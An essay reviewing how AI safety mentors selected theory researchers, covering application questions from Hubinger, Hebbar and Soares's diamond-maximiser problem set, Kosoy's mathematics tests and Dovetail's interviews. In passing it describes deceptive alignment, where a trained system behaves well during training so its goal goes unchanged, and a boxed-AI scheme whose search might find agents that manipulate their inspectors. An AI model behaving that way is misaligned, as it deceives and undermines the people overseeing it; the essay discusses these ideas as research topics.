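Paleka wrote the answers quickly, in a single pass. Before publishing them, Paleka crossed out claims that no longer seemed right, removed incoherent sentences, redacted some paragraphs and added footnotes, but wrote no new answers. The public version is therefore somewhat tidier than the one the mentors graded.

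In the footnotes, Paleka admits to several kinds of error. Paleka calls an argument about the impact of the chosen risk a stretch, and an example of how writing at the deadline can hurt an applicant's credibility. Paleka had also claimed that language models could not say with certainty whether two texts mean the same thing, but had since seen that newer models were getting quite good at this. In the answer to Gao, Paleka had written that deciding whether two neural networks compute the same function is likely NP-hard, meaning that no efficient general method is expected to exist. Paleka had been almost sure this was an established fact, but later found that it seemed to be still unknown.

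Paleka also reconsidered the classifier answer. It measured similarity with tools from linear algebra because they allowed a short and rigorous solution, but Paleka later thought they probably would not scale to the features of language models. A measure based on KL divergence, which compares probability distributions, seemed more sensible to Paleka.

The last of these is the most relevant to theory, because a fellow who picks a formalism for its neatness could spend weeks on that mistake. An hour of checking would have caught most of the others. A mentor who reads only the submitted answers can't tell these apart, since a rushed applicant and a careless one may write the same sentence. The footnotes are probably better evidence of research ability than the errors are, but the mentors didn't have them. They could have gotten something similar by asking each applicant to name the claim in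 their answer that they trusted least.

One application supports few conclusions. Paleka was accepted despite these errors, so they were not disqualifying, but the post doesn't include the mentors' grades or comments. Strong answers to one set may have made up for weak answers to another, and earlier research experience may also have counted. The post also has no answers from rejected applicants for comparison. If they made the same mistakes about as often, the mistakes were not useful for selecting applicants.

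### Evan Hubinger's later format

Hubinger, who was also a mentor in 2022, used a shorter format in a later round. According to MATS's page for Hubinger's stream, *Deceptive Alignment*, applicants had to write two answers of 250 to 1,000 words each. Both could draw on *Risks from Learned Optimization*, a paper Hubinger co-wrote about the possibility that training produces a model with its own goal, which may differ from the goal it was trained for.

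For the first answer, applicants had to briefly summarise the paper's most important arguments without using any terminology specific to it. This is a distillation with one extra restriction, which is mostly what makes it a test of understanding. An applicant can write that a mesa-optimiser may be deceptively aligned without understanding either term. In plain words, this becomes something like "a trained system that plans towards its own goal may behave well during training so that nobody changes that goal". To write that, the applicant has to explain why good behaviour would serve the system, which is the central step of the argument. The applicant also has to decide which arguments matter most, so the summary tests some judgement as well as comprehension.

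Another mentor, Dan Hendrycks, set a looser version of the task, in which disagreement was optional. He asked for a summary of two essays and offered bonus points for substantive discussion or disagreement. The applicant Kay published an answer in *SERI MATS*.

Hubinger made it harder to avoid taking a position. For the second answer, the applicant chose one of three prompts:

- which argument in the paper is most likely to be wrong, and why;
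- whether most of the existential risk from AI comes from inner alignment (whether the model pursues the goal it was trained for), outer alignment (whether that goal is what people want), or neither;
- one way to structure a training process to reduce inner alignment problems.

These prompts test different abilities, so it is hard to compare applicants who chose different ones. The first prompt is probably the easiest to grade, since an objection to a particular argument either applies to it or doesn't. Hubinger would also know the paper's weak points better than almost anyone. But a co-author may underrate an objection that rejects the paper's whole approach, so some applicants will choose a safer criticism.

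The application also included an optional challenge question on deceptive alignment, which the page described as difficult and recommended only to people who would enjoy it. This let very strong applicants stand out without making everyone else attempt it, though it also favoured people with time to spare.

Compared with the sets Paleka answered, Hubinger's form required less writing and gave more weight to understanding one body of work. It had nothing like Armstrong's undefined notion, unless the applicant took on the challenge. Hubinger also warned applicants that mentoring would be fairly hands-off and that fellows would have to carry out projects largely on their own. Two short essays about a published paper give little evidence that an applicant can work this way.

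## The Hebbar and Soares problem set of October 2022

For the winter 2022 round, Vivek Hebbar and Nate Soares set their applicants four problems, which were longer and more open-ended than any that Paleka had answered. Soares worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley non-profit that has long studied agent foundations, and was going to mentor jointly with Hebbar, a younger researcher. They described the problems as basically research questions and expected good answers to be valuable as research. MIRI would award prizes, likely around $5,000 for an excellent submission.

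### The problems and the rules

1. The applicant picks an alignment proposal and a specific task for the AI, then tests the proposal against arguments from Eliezer Yudkowsky's list of reasons to expect advanced AI to end in disaster. Yudkowsky co-founded MIRI.
2. The applicant has a computer with unlimited speed and memory, and describes a scheme for using it to create an AI that will maximise the amount of diamond in the universe.
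3. The applicant distils a long technical text, such as ARC's ELK report, into a summary of the main idea and a summary of what must be true of the world for the idea to work, each of at most 100 words. Summaries of the key points follow.
4. The applicant reads Yudkowsky's list or one of two responses to it, by Paul Christiano of ARC and by DeepMind's alignment team, and analyses one specific point.

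Every applicant had to attempt either the first three parts of problem 1 or all of problem 2. Hebbar and Soares advised applicants to focus on one or two of the hard problems and leave the other hard ones blank. This limits the length of the application, and a mentor learns more from one idea that an applicant has tested until it failed than from four first impressions. Because of the compulsory part, nobody could apply with a distillation alone, although Hebbar and Soares set the distillation problem largely to find people who were good at explaining technical work.

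The word counts were estimates of the length of a typical good answer. Applicants could write more, and those with many ideas were told not to bother shortening their answers. This spares applicants some editing and lets a grader see reasoning that a tidy essay would leave out, but it also gives the grader much more to read.

### Testing an argument against a proposal

Yudkowsky's arguments are general, so applicants asked about them may simply repeat them. Problem 1 made this difficult by requiring applicants to first describe the proposal, the task and the training process in as much concrete detail as possible. One sample task was to protect a diamond in a room from robbers, drones and other attacks, using cameras, motion sensors and weapons. Applicants then chose two or three of Yudkowsky's arguments and wrote about 250 words on each, explaining what it meant for this proposal, whether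 it was valid, what exactly would go wrong during training, and what kind of set-up would make the argument fail.

Suppose the proposal is to train the guard on 10,000 simulated robberies and reward it whenever the diamond is still in the room at the end. The applicant picks the argument that a system can learn a goal that only coincides with the intended one during training. A weak answer repeats this and adds that the guard might therefore be misaligned. A concrete answer specifies the other goal. Everyone who enters the room in the simulations is a robber, so the guard may learn to keep people out, and it will then attack the real owner who walks in. Specifying the goal also exposes a loophole, because the guard can't learn this goal if the owner visits in some of the simulations.

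In the next part, applicants had to write about 200 words changing the proposal to get around one of the arguments. Those who doubted their own fix had to say whether more brainstorming of the same kind would eventually succeed or whether some obstacle ruled out every fix of that kind. In the example, the applicant might reply that adding the owner's visits removes one wrong goal but leaves others, such as admitting anyone who looks like the owner, and that no finite list of simulations can remove them all. A mentor can argue with that claim and learn much more from it than from the fix. In an optional last part, applicants could describe the broadest class of proposals that their objections would rule out. The whole answer would be 700 to 1,150 words, plus the description of the training process.

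### A first program for making diamond

The diamond problem removes two of the usual difficulties. It allows unlimited computing power, so no method is too slow, and diamond is far easier to define than what people value. Yudkowsky (2015) had already posed much the same problem in *Diamond maximizer*, to separate the difficulties caused by the complexity of human values from those that remain even when the goal is simple.

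Hebbar and Soares said the question was largely a test of concrete thinking. Ideally, they wanted detailed pseudocode, since verbal descriptions often hide how hard it is to specify a component. Here is a verbal answer: the AI learns an accurate model of the world and takes the actions that lead to the most diamond. It sounds complete. As a program, it looks something like this:

```
for every program m up to N bits long:
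    run m on the actions taken so far
    keep m if its outputs match the observations so far
for every plan p:
    score(p) = sum over the kept m of weight(m) × diamond(m, p)
take the first action of the plan with the highest score
repeat
```

Each program m is a candidate model of the world. It takes the AI's actions as input and outputs what the AI's sensors would show. Each extra bit of length halves a program's weight. Suppose only two programs fit the observations, one of 100 bits and one of 102. Their weights are 0.8 and 0.2. Plan A would make 10 tonnes of diamond according to the shorter program and none according to the longer one, so it scores 8. Plan B would make 6 tonnes according to both, so it scores 6 and the AI chooses plan A.

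An applicant who gets this far can turn a vague aim into an algorithm, but may have read about it, because the first half is close to Solomonoff induction, a well-known idealised method of prediction that weights programs by their length. If each program's running time were limited, an unlimited computer could carry out every line except the one that calls diamond(m, p), a function nobody has written. In the verbal answer, the words "lead to the most diamond" obscured this gap.

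### Finding diamond inside a model

*Diamond maximizer* precisely defines the amount of diamond as the total time that carbon atoms spend covalently bonded to exactly four other carbon atoms. A thousand such atoms at rest for ten seconds are worth 10,000 atom-seconds. The gap arises because the program selects world-models only for predicting the sensors correctly, and nothing makes them store the world as atoms.

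One surviving model might keep a list of atoms with their proton counts, which the function can search for sixes. Another might predict the same sensor readings from a grid of field values, with no list of atoms, so the function returns zero for every plan. If the second model is ten bits shorter, it has about a thousand times the weight of the first, yet it has no influence on what the AI does. The AI acts instead on less probable models in which the function happens to find something. In some of these, the function will treat numbers that have nothing to do with carbon as carbon. A model with only a 30,000th of the weight can still determine which plan the AI chooses if the function returns a million times as much diamond for it.

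This is the problem of ontology identification, meaning how to find what a goal refers to inside a model that may describe the world in unfamiliar terms. The easiest first repair is to count the diamonds in the predicted camera images, since every model outputs those. But a photograph of a large heap of diamonds then scores as high as the heap itself, as with the thief in ARC's vault. An applicant who proposes this repair without noticing the flaw has probably not imagined running the program.

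A better repair is to allow only models written in terms of known physics, so that the function always looks in the right place. One applicant proposed this and later published an expanded answer. Physicists write down the best current laws, add known facts about the Earth and readings from reliable sensors, and have the computer discard every simulated history that doesn't fit. If no history is left, they revise the laws and try again. The drawback, which the applicant pointed out, is that the physics is fixed once the search for an AI begins, so a design that would make more diamond by exploiting some undiscovered law will do badly in the simulation and lose.

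Jeremy Gillen, who joined Soares and Hebbar's team at MIRI in 2023, describes a more flexible attempt in *Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience*, a LessWrong dialogue by Bird Concept, Kwa and Raemon (2023). Hypotheses in Solomonoff induction are completely separate, so the meaning of "diamond" doesn't carry over from one to the next. Gillen instead started with an agent that modeled the world as a Bayes net, in which hypotheses can share variables. The agent could replace part of the net with a more detailed version while the goal stayed attached to the same variable, at least some of the time. A colleague, Peter Barnett, then noticed that this agent couldn't plan to gather evidence. Fixing this required the agent to model its own future planning, which led to the other main place where the simple program breaks.

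### An agent inside the world it models

The program treats the AI's actions as inputs from outside the world, but the computer is a physical object, made partly of materials that could become diamond.

Suppose the AI can make one tonne of diamond a year for 100 years. A second plan is the same, except that the AI dismantles its own computer at the end of the first year and turns the parts into ten extra tonnes. The loop keeps supplying actions to every model after the computer is gone, so the second plan scores 110 tonnes against 100 and the AI chooses it, but the plan actually produces only 11. Past observations can't correct the mistake, because the computer was running during all of them. This is often called the anvil problem, after an agent that sees no harm in dropping an anvil on its own head.

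The obvious answer, including the computer in the model, leads to an infinite regress. The computer simulates the world, so an exact model would have to simulate a computer that is simulating a computer, and so on. An applicant who finds this regress unaided has understood something important about agents, which would be a good sign even if the answer stopped there.

The applicant with the physics simulation also proposed putting the computer in a sealed box that lets out as little influence as possible. The simulation would treat the box as empty until it opened. The computer would then try every possible state of a second machine's memory, simulating each one in the opened box and calculating how much diamond the universe would go on to contain. The state that produced the most diamond would become the AI. Because each candidate is now a physical object in the simulated world, one that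 destroys itself early gets a low score. A good enough seal also removes the regress.

The applicant put the chance that this would work at no more than 15% and listed eight problems with it. The most worrying was that a search through so many simulated worlds might find agents that could manipulate the physicists who inspect the results. The applicant also noticed that the question didn't specify whether the infinite computer was a physical system, which matters a great deal. *Diamond maximizer* includes an easier version in which the computer is outside the universe, and the main difficulty left is then probably finding diamond in the model. Either reading seems acceptable if the applicant states it, but switching between them partway through the answer hides a problem.

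### Why applicants had to submit failures

Hebbar and Soares asked applicants to write down every difficulty they noticed, every idea they considered and why each failed idea didn't work, even if nothing promising was left. They told applicants to include all their thoughts and not to worry about polish. They also asked applicants to suppose that they had run their solution and it had failed, and to explain how it failed.

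This makes noticing one's own confusion part of the answer. Hebbar and Soares asked for doubts at the start, whereas Paleka's corrections came too late for the mentors to consider. The question about failure is useful even for applicants who think the scheme will work, because it makes them look for the weakest component. It also makes grading easier when nobody has a solution. Of two applicants without one, one may still be able to list six failed schemes and say which line of each program failed.

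Applicants can easily pad the list, however, because anyone who had read about the diamond problem could name ontology identification and the anvil problem without having run into either. A grader can check whether each difficulty refers to something in the applicant's own scheme. For example, "my function returns zero on any model without a list of atoms" describes a fault in a particular scheme, while "the AI might have the wrong ontology" could be written about any answer.

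On 18 October, less than a week before the deadline, Hebbar and Soares added that anyone who used deep learning had to specify the architecture, the loss function and any regularisation (a penalty that favours simpler or smaller solutions), and explain why the trained system would generalise as claimed. Without this requirement, someone could have filled the gap in the program with "train a network to make diamonds" as easily as with the verbal answer.

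### What the distillation asked for

Problem 3 involved reading 10 to 100 pages. The first summary tested comprehension and compression. The second, on what must be true for the idea to work, was harder to produce by paraphrase because writers often leave their assumptions unstated.

Shard theory, one of the suggested texts, holds that training gives a system many separate values, or shards, each of which is active in certain situations. A summary could say that developers should therefore arrange the training so that the right shards form. This assumes that those shards will still guide the system after it has become much more capable and begun to reflect on its own values. An applicant who states this assumption has found the point that Soares disputed most. Unlike Hubinger's later ban on technical terms, the 100-word limits mainly test whether applicants know which parts of an argument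 the rest depends on.

### Objections to the problem set

The set may have rewarded agreement with its authors. Two of the four problems start from Yudkowsky's list, and the diamond problem also came from MIRI's circle. An applicant who thinks the list is mostly wrong might reasonably expect a low grade. But applicants had several opportunities to disagree. Problem 1 explicitly asks for flaws and loopholes in the arguments, its optional part lets applicants conclude that a proposal is promising, and two of the three texts for problem 4 are other researchers' responses to the list.

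They might not have received equal credit. Alex Turner, a mentor in the same round, thought that simple techniques such as reward signals could solve a version of the diamond problem in which the AI only has to make a lot of diamond. Soares objected that such training would also produce goals loosely related to diamond, such as a liking for glittering things or for being near diamonds, and that the AI might favour any of them after reflection. He added that the real problem was to build an AI that definitely maximises one simple thing. Turner would probably have given a careful answer along his own lines a better grade than Soares would have, partly because they disagreed about how training works and partly because they disagreed about which question the applicant was supposed to answer.

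For this stream, some preference for people who shared the outlook may have been reasonable. Thomas Kwa, who worked on the MIRI team, says the entire point of the project was to understand Soares's views and research style and bet on them. He advises anyone in a similar position to start with a better understanding of Soares's worldview than he had. A mentor with one unusual approach to teach needs fellows who can use it. A whole programme that selected this way would run a greater risk, because it would keep admitting people with the same blind spots.

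Prior reading helped too, though the mentors tried to limit the advantage. For problem 1 they recommended either a proposal the applicant already knew or one from a collection of eleven short descriptions, so that nobody wasted time on difficult write-ups. Applicants needed almost no background to start the diamond problem, but newcomers had to work out in a few weeks ideas that others had been able to read about since 2015.

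The complaint about unpaid research is stronger here than for most applications, because Hebbar and Soares openly expected useful results. The prizes only partly address it, since most applicants would not win one. Offering a choice of problems helped somewhat more, because people could work on whatever interested them most and keep the result. The diamond answer, for instance, became a public essay. Its writer had a different concern, that reasoning about an impossible computer might distort people's intuitions about real AI systems. Soares would presumably reply that a solution would teach researchers how to aim a powerful system at any target, even if nobody could ever run the solution.

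### Who was selected and how the work went

Unlike ARC, MIRI does not appear to have announced any winners, so it is unclear whether it paid out a single prize.

There is better evidence about who got into the programme, though not about why. The winter cohort had 58 fellows, according to MATS's *Winter 2023*. One of them was the applicant with the sealed computer. *The Alignment Problems*, an essay written during that winter's programme, quotes the diamond answer as an earlier post by the same author and thanks Hebbar for discussions. So a candid answer with a 15% chance of success did not prevent admission, though the writer may have been in another mentor's stream.

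In the dialogue by Bird Concept and colleagues, Kwa describes the MIRI team that Soares loosely mentored. Hebbar, Barnett and Kwa formed the original team in September 2022, before applications closed, so they cannot have been selected through the problem set. James Lucassen and Thomas Larsen joined from MATS around January 2023. Gillen joined in May, after working on a project with Larsen.

Larsen is the team member most likely to have been selected through this test. According to MATS's *Thomas Larsen*, he was in the winter cohort with Soares and continued that work at MIRI. But he had already been a fellow under another mentor, John Wentworth, the previous summer, so Soares and Hebbar may have known his research. No public source connects Lucassen to their stream. The cohort also began with six weeks of online work, so mentors would have had more than an application to judge by when they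 expanded the team. Larsen may well have entered MATS through the test, but there is no evidence that it decided either man's place at MIRI.

Their later careers don't settle the question either, because both stayed in the field but neither now has a job much like solving the diamond problem. Larsen left to found the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy organisation, and now works at the AI Futures Project. Lucassen is on the technical staff of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, working on subjects such as AI control and scheming, according to MATS's *James Lucassen*.

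Members of the team judged the year at MIRI differently. Kwa was underwhelmed by the output and frustrated by the process. Gillen called the project a failure by the standard of solving any part of alignment, but had learned more in six months than in any other period of life. Barnett's view was between these two, and Hebbar was still fairly excited about a direction begun in June 2023. Their assessments are weak evidence about the test, because at most two of the six people could have been selected through it and the project had many other problems. Nobody on the team had much research experience. Soares saw them for about one week in six, withheld many of his ideas for fear of speeding up AI capabilities, and recalled that he had agreed to mentor them only reluctantly.

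The account is more useful as a description of the job. Gillen found that making a concrete model was the main bottleneck, because potential problems felt small and easy to patch until there was a tiny version to work through on paper. The diamond problem tests this skill quite directly, and Gillen's attempt ran into the same difficulty with self-reference.

Kwa had more trouble with an earlier step, finding the problem. He describes Soares's method as first finding two conflicting intuitions, one that something is possible and one that it is impossible, and then working through cases and theorems until the conflict disappears. Kwa felt competent at the second part but never learned to do the first. The problem set gave applicants a good problem and asked them to make progress on it, so someone with Kwa's strengths and weaknesses could have done very well. A fifth question, asking applicants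 to find a conflict of their own and make a first attempt to resolve it, would have come closer to testing the first part.

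## Mathematics problems set by Vanessa Kosoy and colleagues

Vanessa Kosoy, who directs AI research at ALTER, gives new fellows a list of projects to choose from, so they don't have to find their own problem, the step Kwa never learned. Because they do have to prove things, Kosoy has used mathematics problems to select people, and two colleagues did the same for a course that teaches the background.

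Kosoy's research programme, the learning-theoretic agenda, aims at a general mathematical theory of intelligent agents with limited computing power. It starts from AIXI, Marcus Hutter's model of an ideal agent, which predicts by Solomonoff induction and picks the actions with the highest expected reward, much like the program for making diamond. No computer could run AIXI, so Kosoy wants a theory of agents that one could run, with proofs of how fast they learn. Many of its tools come from learning theory, the branch of computer science that studies how much data a learner needs, or how many mistakes it must make, before it does well. In the overview *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), Kosoy concedes that a proof that some AI design is aligned would not give certainty. But people would then only have to check the proof's assumptions, which Kosoy considers much better than relying on a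 series of informal steps that may have hidden assumptions.

The overview also answers Soares's claim that alignment researchers don't "stack", that is, that adding people to a research programme doesn't help much. Kosoy thinks the learning-theoretic agenda has plenty of problems that people could start now and work on in parallel. This disagreement probably explains much of the difference between the two mentors' tests, since Soares needed people who could make sense of a confused question, while Kosoy could use anyone able to make a half-finished idea rigorous.

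### Kosoy's rounds of selection

Kosoy was a mentor in the same winter 2022 round as Hebbar and Soares. One fellow from that cohort later took a long-term position working on the agenda. This is encouraging, but it is weak evidence about the selection questions, because the fellow may have learned the necessary skills during the programme.

Kosoy joined the following winter's round at the last moment. MATS took applications for it from 20 October to 17 November 2023. MATS's page for her stream, *Agent foundations*, says ideal candidates had proved difficult original theorems, made vague ideas rigorous, and used the literature to fill gaps in their knowledge. They also needed a background in the theory of computation, probability theory, general topology and functional analysis. Fellows would get a one-hour group call each week, replies to messages usually within a day or two, and detailed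 comments on drafts, so anyone who lacked the required mathematics would have had to learn it mostly alone.

Applicants had to answer a linked set of mathematical problems. The page gives no marking scheme. After applications closed, one applicant publicly asked Kosoy for a short overview of the intended approaches and wanted to know what knowledge or skill the questions were meant to test. The applicant expected to manage "tedious proofs" for questions 1 and 3, with little insight that would carry over to other problems, but had no method for answering question 2. The comment has no reply.

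Mentors have a reason not to explain the intended solution, since doing so makes the problem hard to reuse. But an applicant who doesn't know how the answers will be graded can't decide whether to spend the remaining time shortening two dull proofs or making a little progress on the question that seems impossible. Kosoy could have explained the grading before the deadline without revealing the solutions.

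Kosoy (2025), in *[Closed] Gauging Interest for a Learning-Theoretic Agenda Mentorship Programme*, planned a separate three-month programme with two to four places. The typical applicant would be a doctoral student or postdoctoral researcher in mathematics or computer science. Applicants needed experience of proving non-trivial original theorems, but credentials were optional. People could express interest from February. In early April, Kosoy would send them a test with several mathematics problems, and they would have until 1 May to return it.

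One reader asked to see the list of projects before applying, because the application would take a fair amount of time, and Kosoy added some examples. Kosoy later commented that interest had been modest and asked what had deterred people. One person had postponed the decision until after the learning theory course. The programme then did not go ahead for lack of funding, and it is unclear whether anyone had taken the test by then.

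In 2026 Kosoy mentored through the summer fellowship run by Principles of Intelligence (PrincInt, formerly PIBBSS), an organisation that brings researchers from other fields into AI safety. Kosoy's call for applicants repeats the 2025 requirements almost word for word but mentions no test. It appeared on 14 January, the day PrincInt had advertised as the fellowship's deadline, which left little time for a problem set. PrincInt's own selection process doesn't include one either. For the following round, now under way in Cape Town, it asked for a CV, a personal statement and optional work samples, and then held interviews.

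### The entry questions for a learning theory course

In *Announcement*, Gergely and Kōshin offered a six-week online course in early 2025 on the basics of learning theory. Gergely Szucs, who gave the lectures, has a doctorate in mathematics and had worked with Kosoy for two years. He had written a set of questions for an AI safety workshop the previous summer. After the workshop, the organisers decided to design a course to teach people what they needed to solve them, and the six weeks were a trial of its opening part.

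Applicants had to submit written solutions to a set of entry problems. The organisers intended one problem to be fairly straightforward and another to be challenging, and they welcomed partial solutions. They used the answers both to select participants and to set the course's difficulty. Unusually for an entrance test, they wanted a group with similar levels of skill. A fellowship wants the strongest applicants it can get, but in a class that solves problems together, someone far ahead of the others may fit almost as badly as someone far behind.

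The organisers asked for the mathematical dexterity of a university mathematics student but no knowledge of any particular field. The entry set supplied its own definitions, and applicants' questions about them give some idea of what the test demanded. One asked whether "for any" in a definition meant some pair of states or every pair. The organisers replied that it meant every pair of distinct states, and that no observation sequence could be compatible with both states in a pair. Another applicant then admitted guessing a substantially different meaning from the word "distinguishable".

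An applicant can easily mistake the defined meaning of "distinguishable" for the everyday one. Suppose one state can show red or green, and another can show green or blue. In everyday language the states are distinguishable, because a red or blue light settles which one it is, but under the definition they are not, because both can show green. An applicant who makes this mistake may correctly prove a different theorem from the one set. The error is some evidence of how carefully the applicant reads, but very little evidence of whether they can do mathematics, so a grader would do well to mark the proof under the mistaken definition too.

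The course drew what its organisers called a very promising number of submissions, in the same weeks that Kosoy found interest modest. It also required mathematical answers, so a test alone probably doesn't explain the difference. It asked for only four hours a week, though, and didn't require original theorems. The organisers have no plans to run the course again, but its lectures, notes and homework are now public in *Lectures on statistical learning theory for alignment*, which should make the background easier for newcomers to learn.

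### A worked example

This example comes from the same branch of mathematics as the problems Kosoy and Szucs set, but it is not one of theirs. Every day a learner must answer a yes-or-no question and is then told the right answer. It has 1,024 candidate rules, each of which gives an answer every day. One rule is always right, but the learner doesn't know which. The problem is to show that the learner can limit itself to 10 mistakes, however long this goes on.

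The learner discards any rule that has ever been wrong and goes with the majority of the rest. Whenever it makes a mistake, at least half of the remaining rules were wrong too, so it discards at least half of them. After k mistakes, at most 1,024/2^k rules are left. The perfect rule is always among them, so

1 ≤ 1,024/2^k

which means that 2^k is at most 1,024 and k is at most 10. In a tie the learner can answer either way, because half of the rules are still wrong if it is.

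A grader learns from a bare proof like this that the applicant can find a quantity that shrinks with every mistake and can write down why. The grader also learns a little from the proof's form. An applicant could instead list the steps, from 1,024 rules to 512 to 256 and so on down to 1. That proof is correct and deserves full marks, but it is tedious in the applicant's sense, since someone with a million rules would have to start again. The version with k immediately gives the answer for a million rules, 19.

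The number of mistakes can be limited even with infinitely many rules. For example, if rule 1 gives the answer yes only on day 1, rule 2 only on day 2, and so on, the learner can answer no every day until it is wrong. It makes at most one mistake, because that mistake identifies the rule. A hasty applicant may conclude that the number of mistakes is unlimited because halving an infinite set can leave an infinite set, but this shows only that the halving proof fails for infinitely many rules.

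The claim does fail for some other infinite sets. Suppose each day's question is a number between 0 and 1, and each rule gives the answer yes for every number at or above some threshold. Each day, an opponent can ask about the midpoint of the range where the threshold may still lie and declare the learner's answer wrong. Half of the range remains, so some threshold still fits all the answers so far. The opponent can do the same the next day, so no learner can guarantee a limit on its mistakes.

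An applicant who gets this far has only a failed generalisation, but the grader learns a good deal from it. The applicant has found the step that needs a finite number of rules and tested whether the result holds without that assumption. Kosoy's fellows have produced work of this kind. *Infra-Bayesian Logic*, written during SERI MATS, concerns a logic based on infra-Bayesianism, the part of the agenda that represents a belief as a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. The paper examines several mathematical settings that might repair known faults in the logic and reports that none of them worked. A marking scheme that rewarded only finished proofs would give no credit for such a result.

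A stronger answer changes what the learner has to achieve. If the rules can be put in a list, the learner can give them weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and make the prediction with the most weight behind it among rules that have not yet been wrong. Each mistake removes at least half of the remaining weight. If the perfect rule is seventh on the list, its weight of 1/128 is never removed, so the learner makes at most seven mistakes. Each rule now has its own limit, set by its place on the list, instead of one limit covering them all. The applicant has replaced a false claim with a definition of success that learners can meet, and much of Kosoy's agenda consists of work like this. Solomonoff induction uses weights in the same way to handle infinitely many programs.

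*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* contains a puzzle that shows why new definitions matter. An agent has to type a password of n binary digits and finds out only at the end whether all of them were right. With ten digits there are 1,024 candidates, as many as there were rules, but a wrong guess rules out only one candidate instead of half of them. The agent may therefore fail 1,023 times before it knows the password. Kosoy concludes that the difficulty lies in the usual definition of a learning guarantee, not in the agent. Solving it requires a better guarantee, which nobody can find by following the old proof more carefully.

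The example also assumes that one of the rules is perfect. Without a perfect rule, the learner may eventually discard all of them. It can avoid this by giving every rule a weight of 1 and halving the weight each time the rule is wrong. Whenever the learner makes a mistake, at least half of the total weight was on the wrong side, so the total falls to at most three quarters of what it was. If the best rule is wrong m times, its weight is 1/2^m, and this can't exceed the total:

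1/2^m ≤ 1,024 × (3/4)^k

Solving for k gives at most about 2.41 × (m + 10) mistakes. If the best rule is wrong five times, the learner is wrong at most 36 times. An applicant could find all this in a textbook. The corresponding question for agents, whose actions change what happens next, is much less settled, and the overview lists it among the agenda's main problems. In a 2025 paper, Kosoy changed the prediction problem by letting the learner give several answers at once. Such a prediction counts as correct if it includes a right answer and meets a further condition, which prevents the learner from listing every answer.

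### How hard the problems should be

A problem that every applicant solves, or that none solves, doesn't help a mentor choose between them. Suppose 40 people apply for three places, and the mentor marks each problem only as solved or unsolved. A problem that four people solve is much more useful to this mentor than one that 20 solve, because it leaves four candidates for the three places instead of 20. The problem that 20 solve is less useful even though it separates the most pairs of applicants, meaning pairs in which one person solves it and the other doesn't (400 of the 780 pairs, compared with 144). Kosoy planned to take two to four people in 2025, which is a good reason to set problems that most applicants would fail.

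Test questions can help a teacher plan a course even if they don't distinguish between applicants. If all the applicants had solved the straightforward question, Szucs could have skipped some elementary material. The answers to the harder question showed how advanced the teaching could be. It therefore makes sense to put an easy question and a hard one in the same short test.

Partial credit makes a very hard problem less risky to set. Suppose none of the 40 fully solves a problem, but ten prove a special case and five others find out why the obvious proof fails in general. If the mentor ranks the five above the ten, and the ten above the remaining 25, the problem separates 425 pairs, slightly more than the maximum of 400 for a problem with only two possible marks.

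The ranking is a matter of judgement, though. Another mentor might prefer a proved special case to a diagnosis without a theorem, so grading these problems has some of the same difficulties as grading essays. Fixing the weights in advance helps, as it does with research proposals. Mentors can also split the problem into stages, such as the finite case, a counterexample and a repair, so that they have fewer half-finished arguments to grade.

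### Whether proofs select the right people

Proofs are easier to check than essays or research proposals, and they are hard to bluff, at least for an applicant who has no help from an AI system. If an applicant writes that the number of surviving rules "clearly" halves when there are infinitely many of them, good prose can't hide the mistake.

Such a test also resembles the job more closely in Kosoy's programme than it would in most others. The typical project planned for 2025 was to explain an existing idea in more detail or more rigorously, and perhaps prove some basic results about it.

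The most common complaint about mathematics tests is that they reward training. Anyone who has taken a course on online learning can write down the majority-vote proof from memory, while an equally able topologist might need an hour to find it, and their finished answers look the same. Problems about unfamiliar objects reduce this advantage, since everybody has to begin with the definitions. Rewarding training is also less of a flaw for Kosoy, because fellows need much of that training from the start. A programme that hoped to attract philosophers or biologists would lose good people by testing for it.

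Ready-made problems also leave out most of the work of formalising a vague idea. *MATS Models* reports that Soares considers this the hard step in theory. Kosoy evidently values this skill too, since ideal candidates for the 2023 stream were supposed to have experience with it. The question about infinitely many rules comes somewhat closer to testing it because it doesn't specify what would count as an answer, so the applicant has to choose between one limit for all rules and a separate limit for each.

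No problem set can test whether an applicant would choose worthwhile research problems. This matters little during the fellowship, since Kosoy provides a list of problems. It would matter more afterwards, because Kosoy regarded outstanding participants as prime candidates for further grants and research positions. But by then Kosoy would have had three months of weekly calls with each participant to find out what they wanted to work on next and why.

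## Choosing theorists by interview, past work or project proposal

Some mentors choose theorists without setting them any problems. Dovetail advertised for agent-foundations fellows in 2024, 2025 and 2026, and did not list a set problem among the application steps in any of those years. It asks applicants to discuss research and then make a research plan.

### Dovetail's three rounds

Alex Altair, Dovetail's founder, placed the first advertisement in September 2024, after he received a grant to pay someone to do research with him. Alfred Harwood now leads the group with him. The steps have changed little:

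| Step | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application form | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Short interview | 20 minutes | 20 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Longer interview | 1 hour | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| Written project proposal | 4–8 hours, for $200 | 6–10 hours, for £200 | 6–10 hours, for £200 |
| Interview about the proposal | 1 hour | 1 hour | Not listed |

The short interview is just a conversation. In the longer one, the applicant and the mentors discuss their research interests in detail and come up with possible projects. The applicant then reads and thinks about these and writes a proposal. In the first two rounds, the mentors went through the proposal with the applicant before deciding. Dovetail (2026) planned to decide after reading the proposal.

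In 2026 Dovetail also published one-page descriptions of sample problems, but these were projects a fellow might work on, and applicants did not have to solve them. Dovetail did use a fixed test when it advertised for an illustrator to work in Manim, a programming tool for mathematical animations. It asked applicants for code that would reproduce a particular picture. Anyone can see how close such a copy is to the original, whereas a fellow often has to work out what the problem is before anybody can say what a solution would look like.

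Altair received 14 applications in the first round, interviewed four people and accepted three. A fourth fellow, who had worked with him on an earlier project, joined automatically. Altair therefore selected mostly by application form, rejecting ten people at that stage and one through the interviews and proposal combined.

Altair turned some people down because their mathematics was too weak, and others because their interests were too far from his. Some clearly had no particular interest in agent foundations. He noticed that applicants fell into two fairly distinct groups, those who already belonged to the field's community and those who seemed to be applying to anything related to AI. He also rejected people whose mathematics or career was too advanced for him to help, though a mentor who selected only by mathematics test scores would have chosen them.

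Altair concluded that the process had gone really well and recommended it to anyone running a similar programme. He was very impressed by the applicants and wished he could afford to take more. His opinion as a mentor is based on 14 applications, and he never saw what the rejected applicants would have done. By early 2025 his four fellows had written four explainers, two posts with small original results and two opinion pieces, but no papers. Altair blamed the short time and, to some extent, his own skill as a mentor. He was satisfied enough to extend the fellowship by four months.

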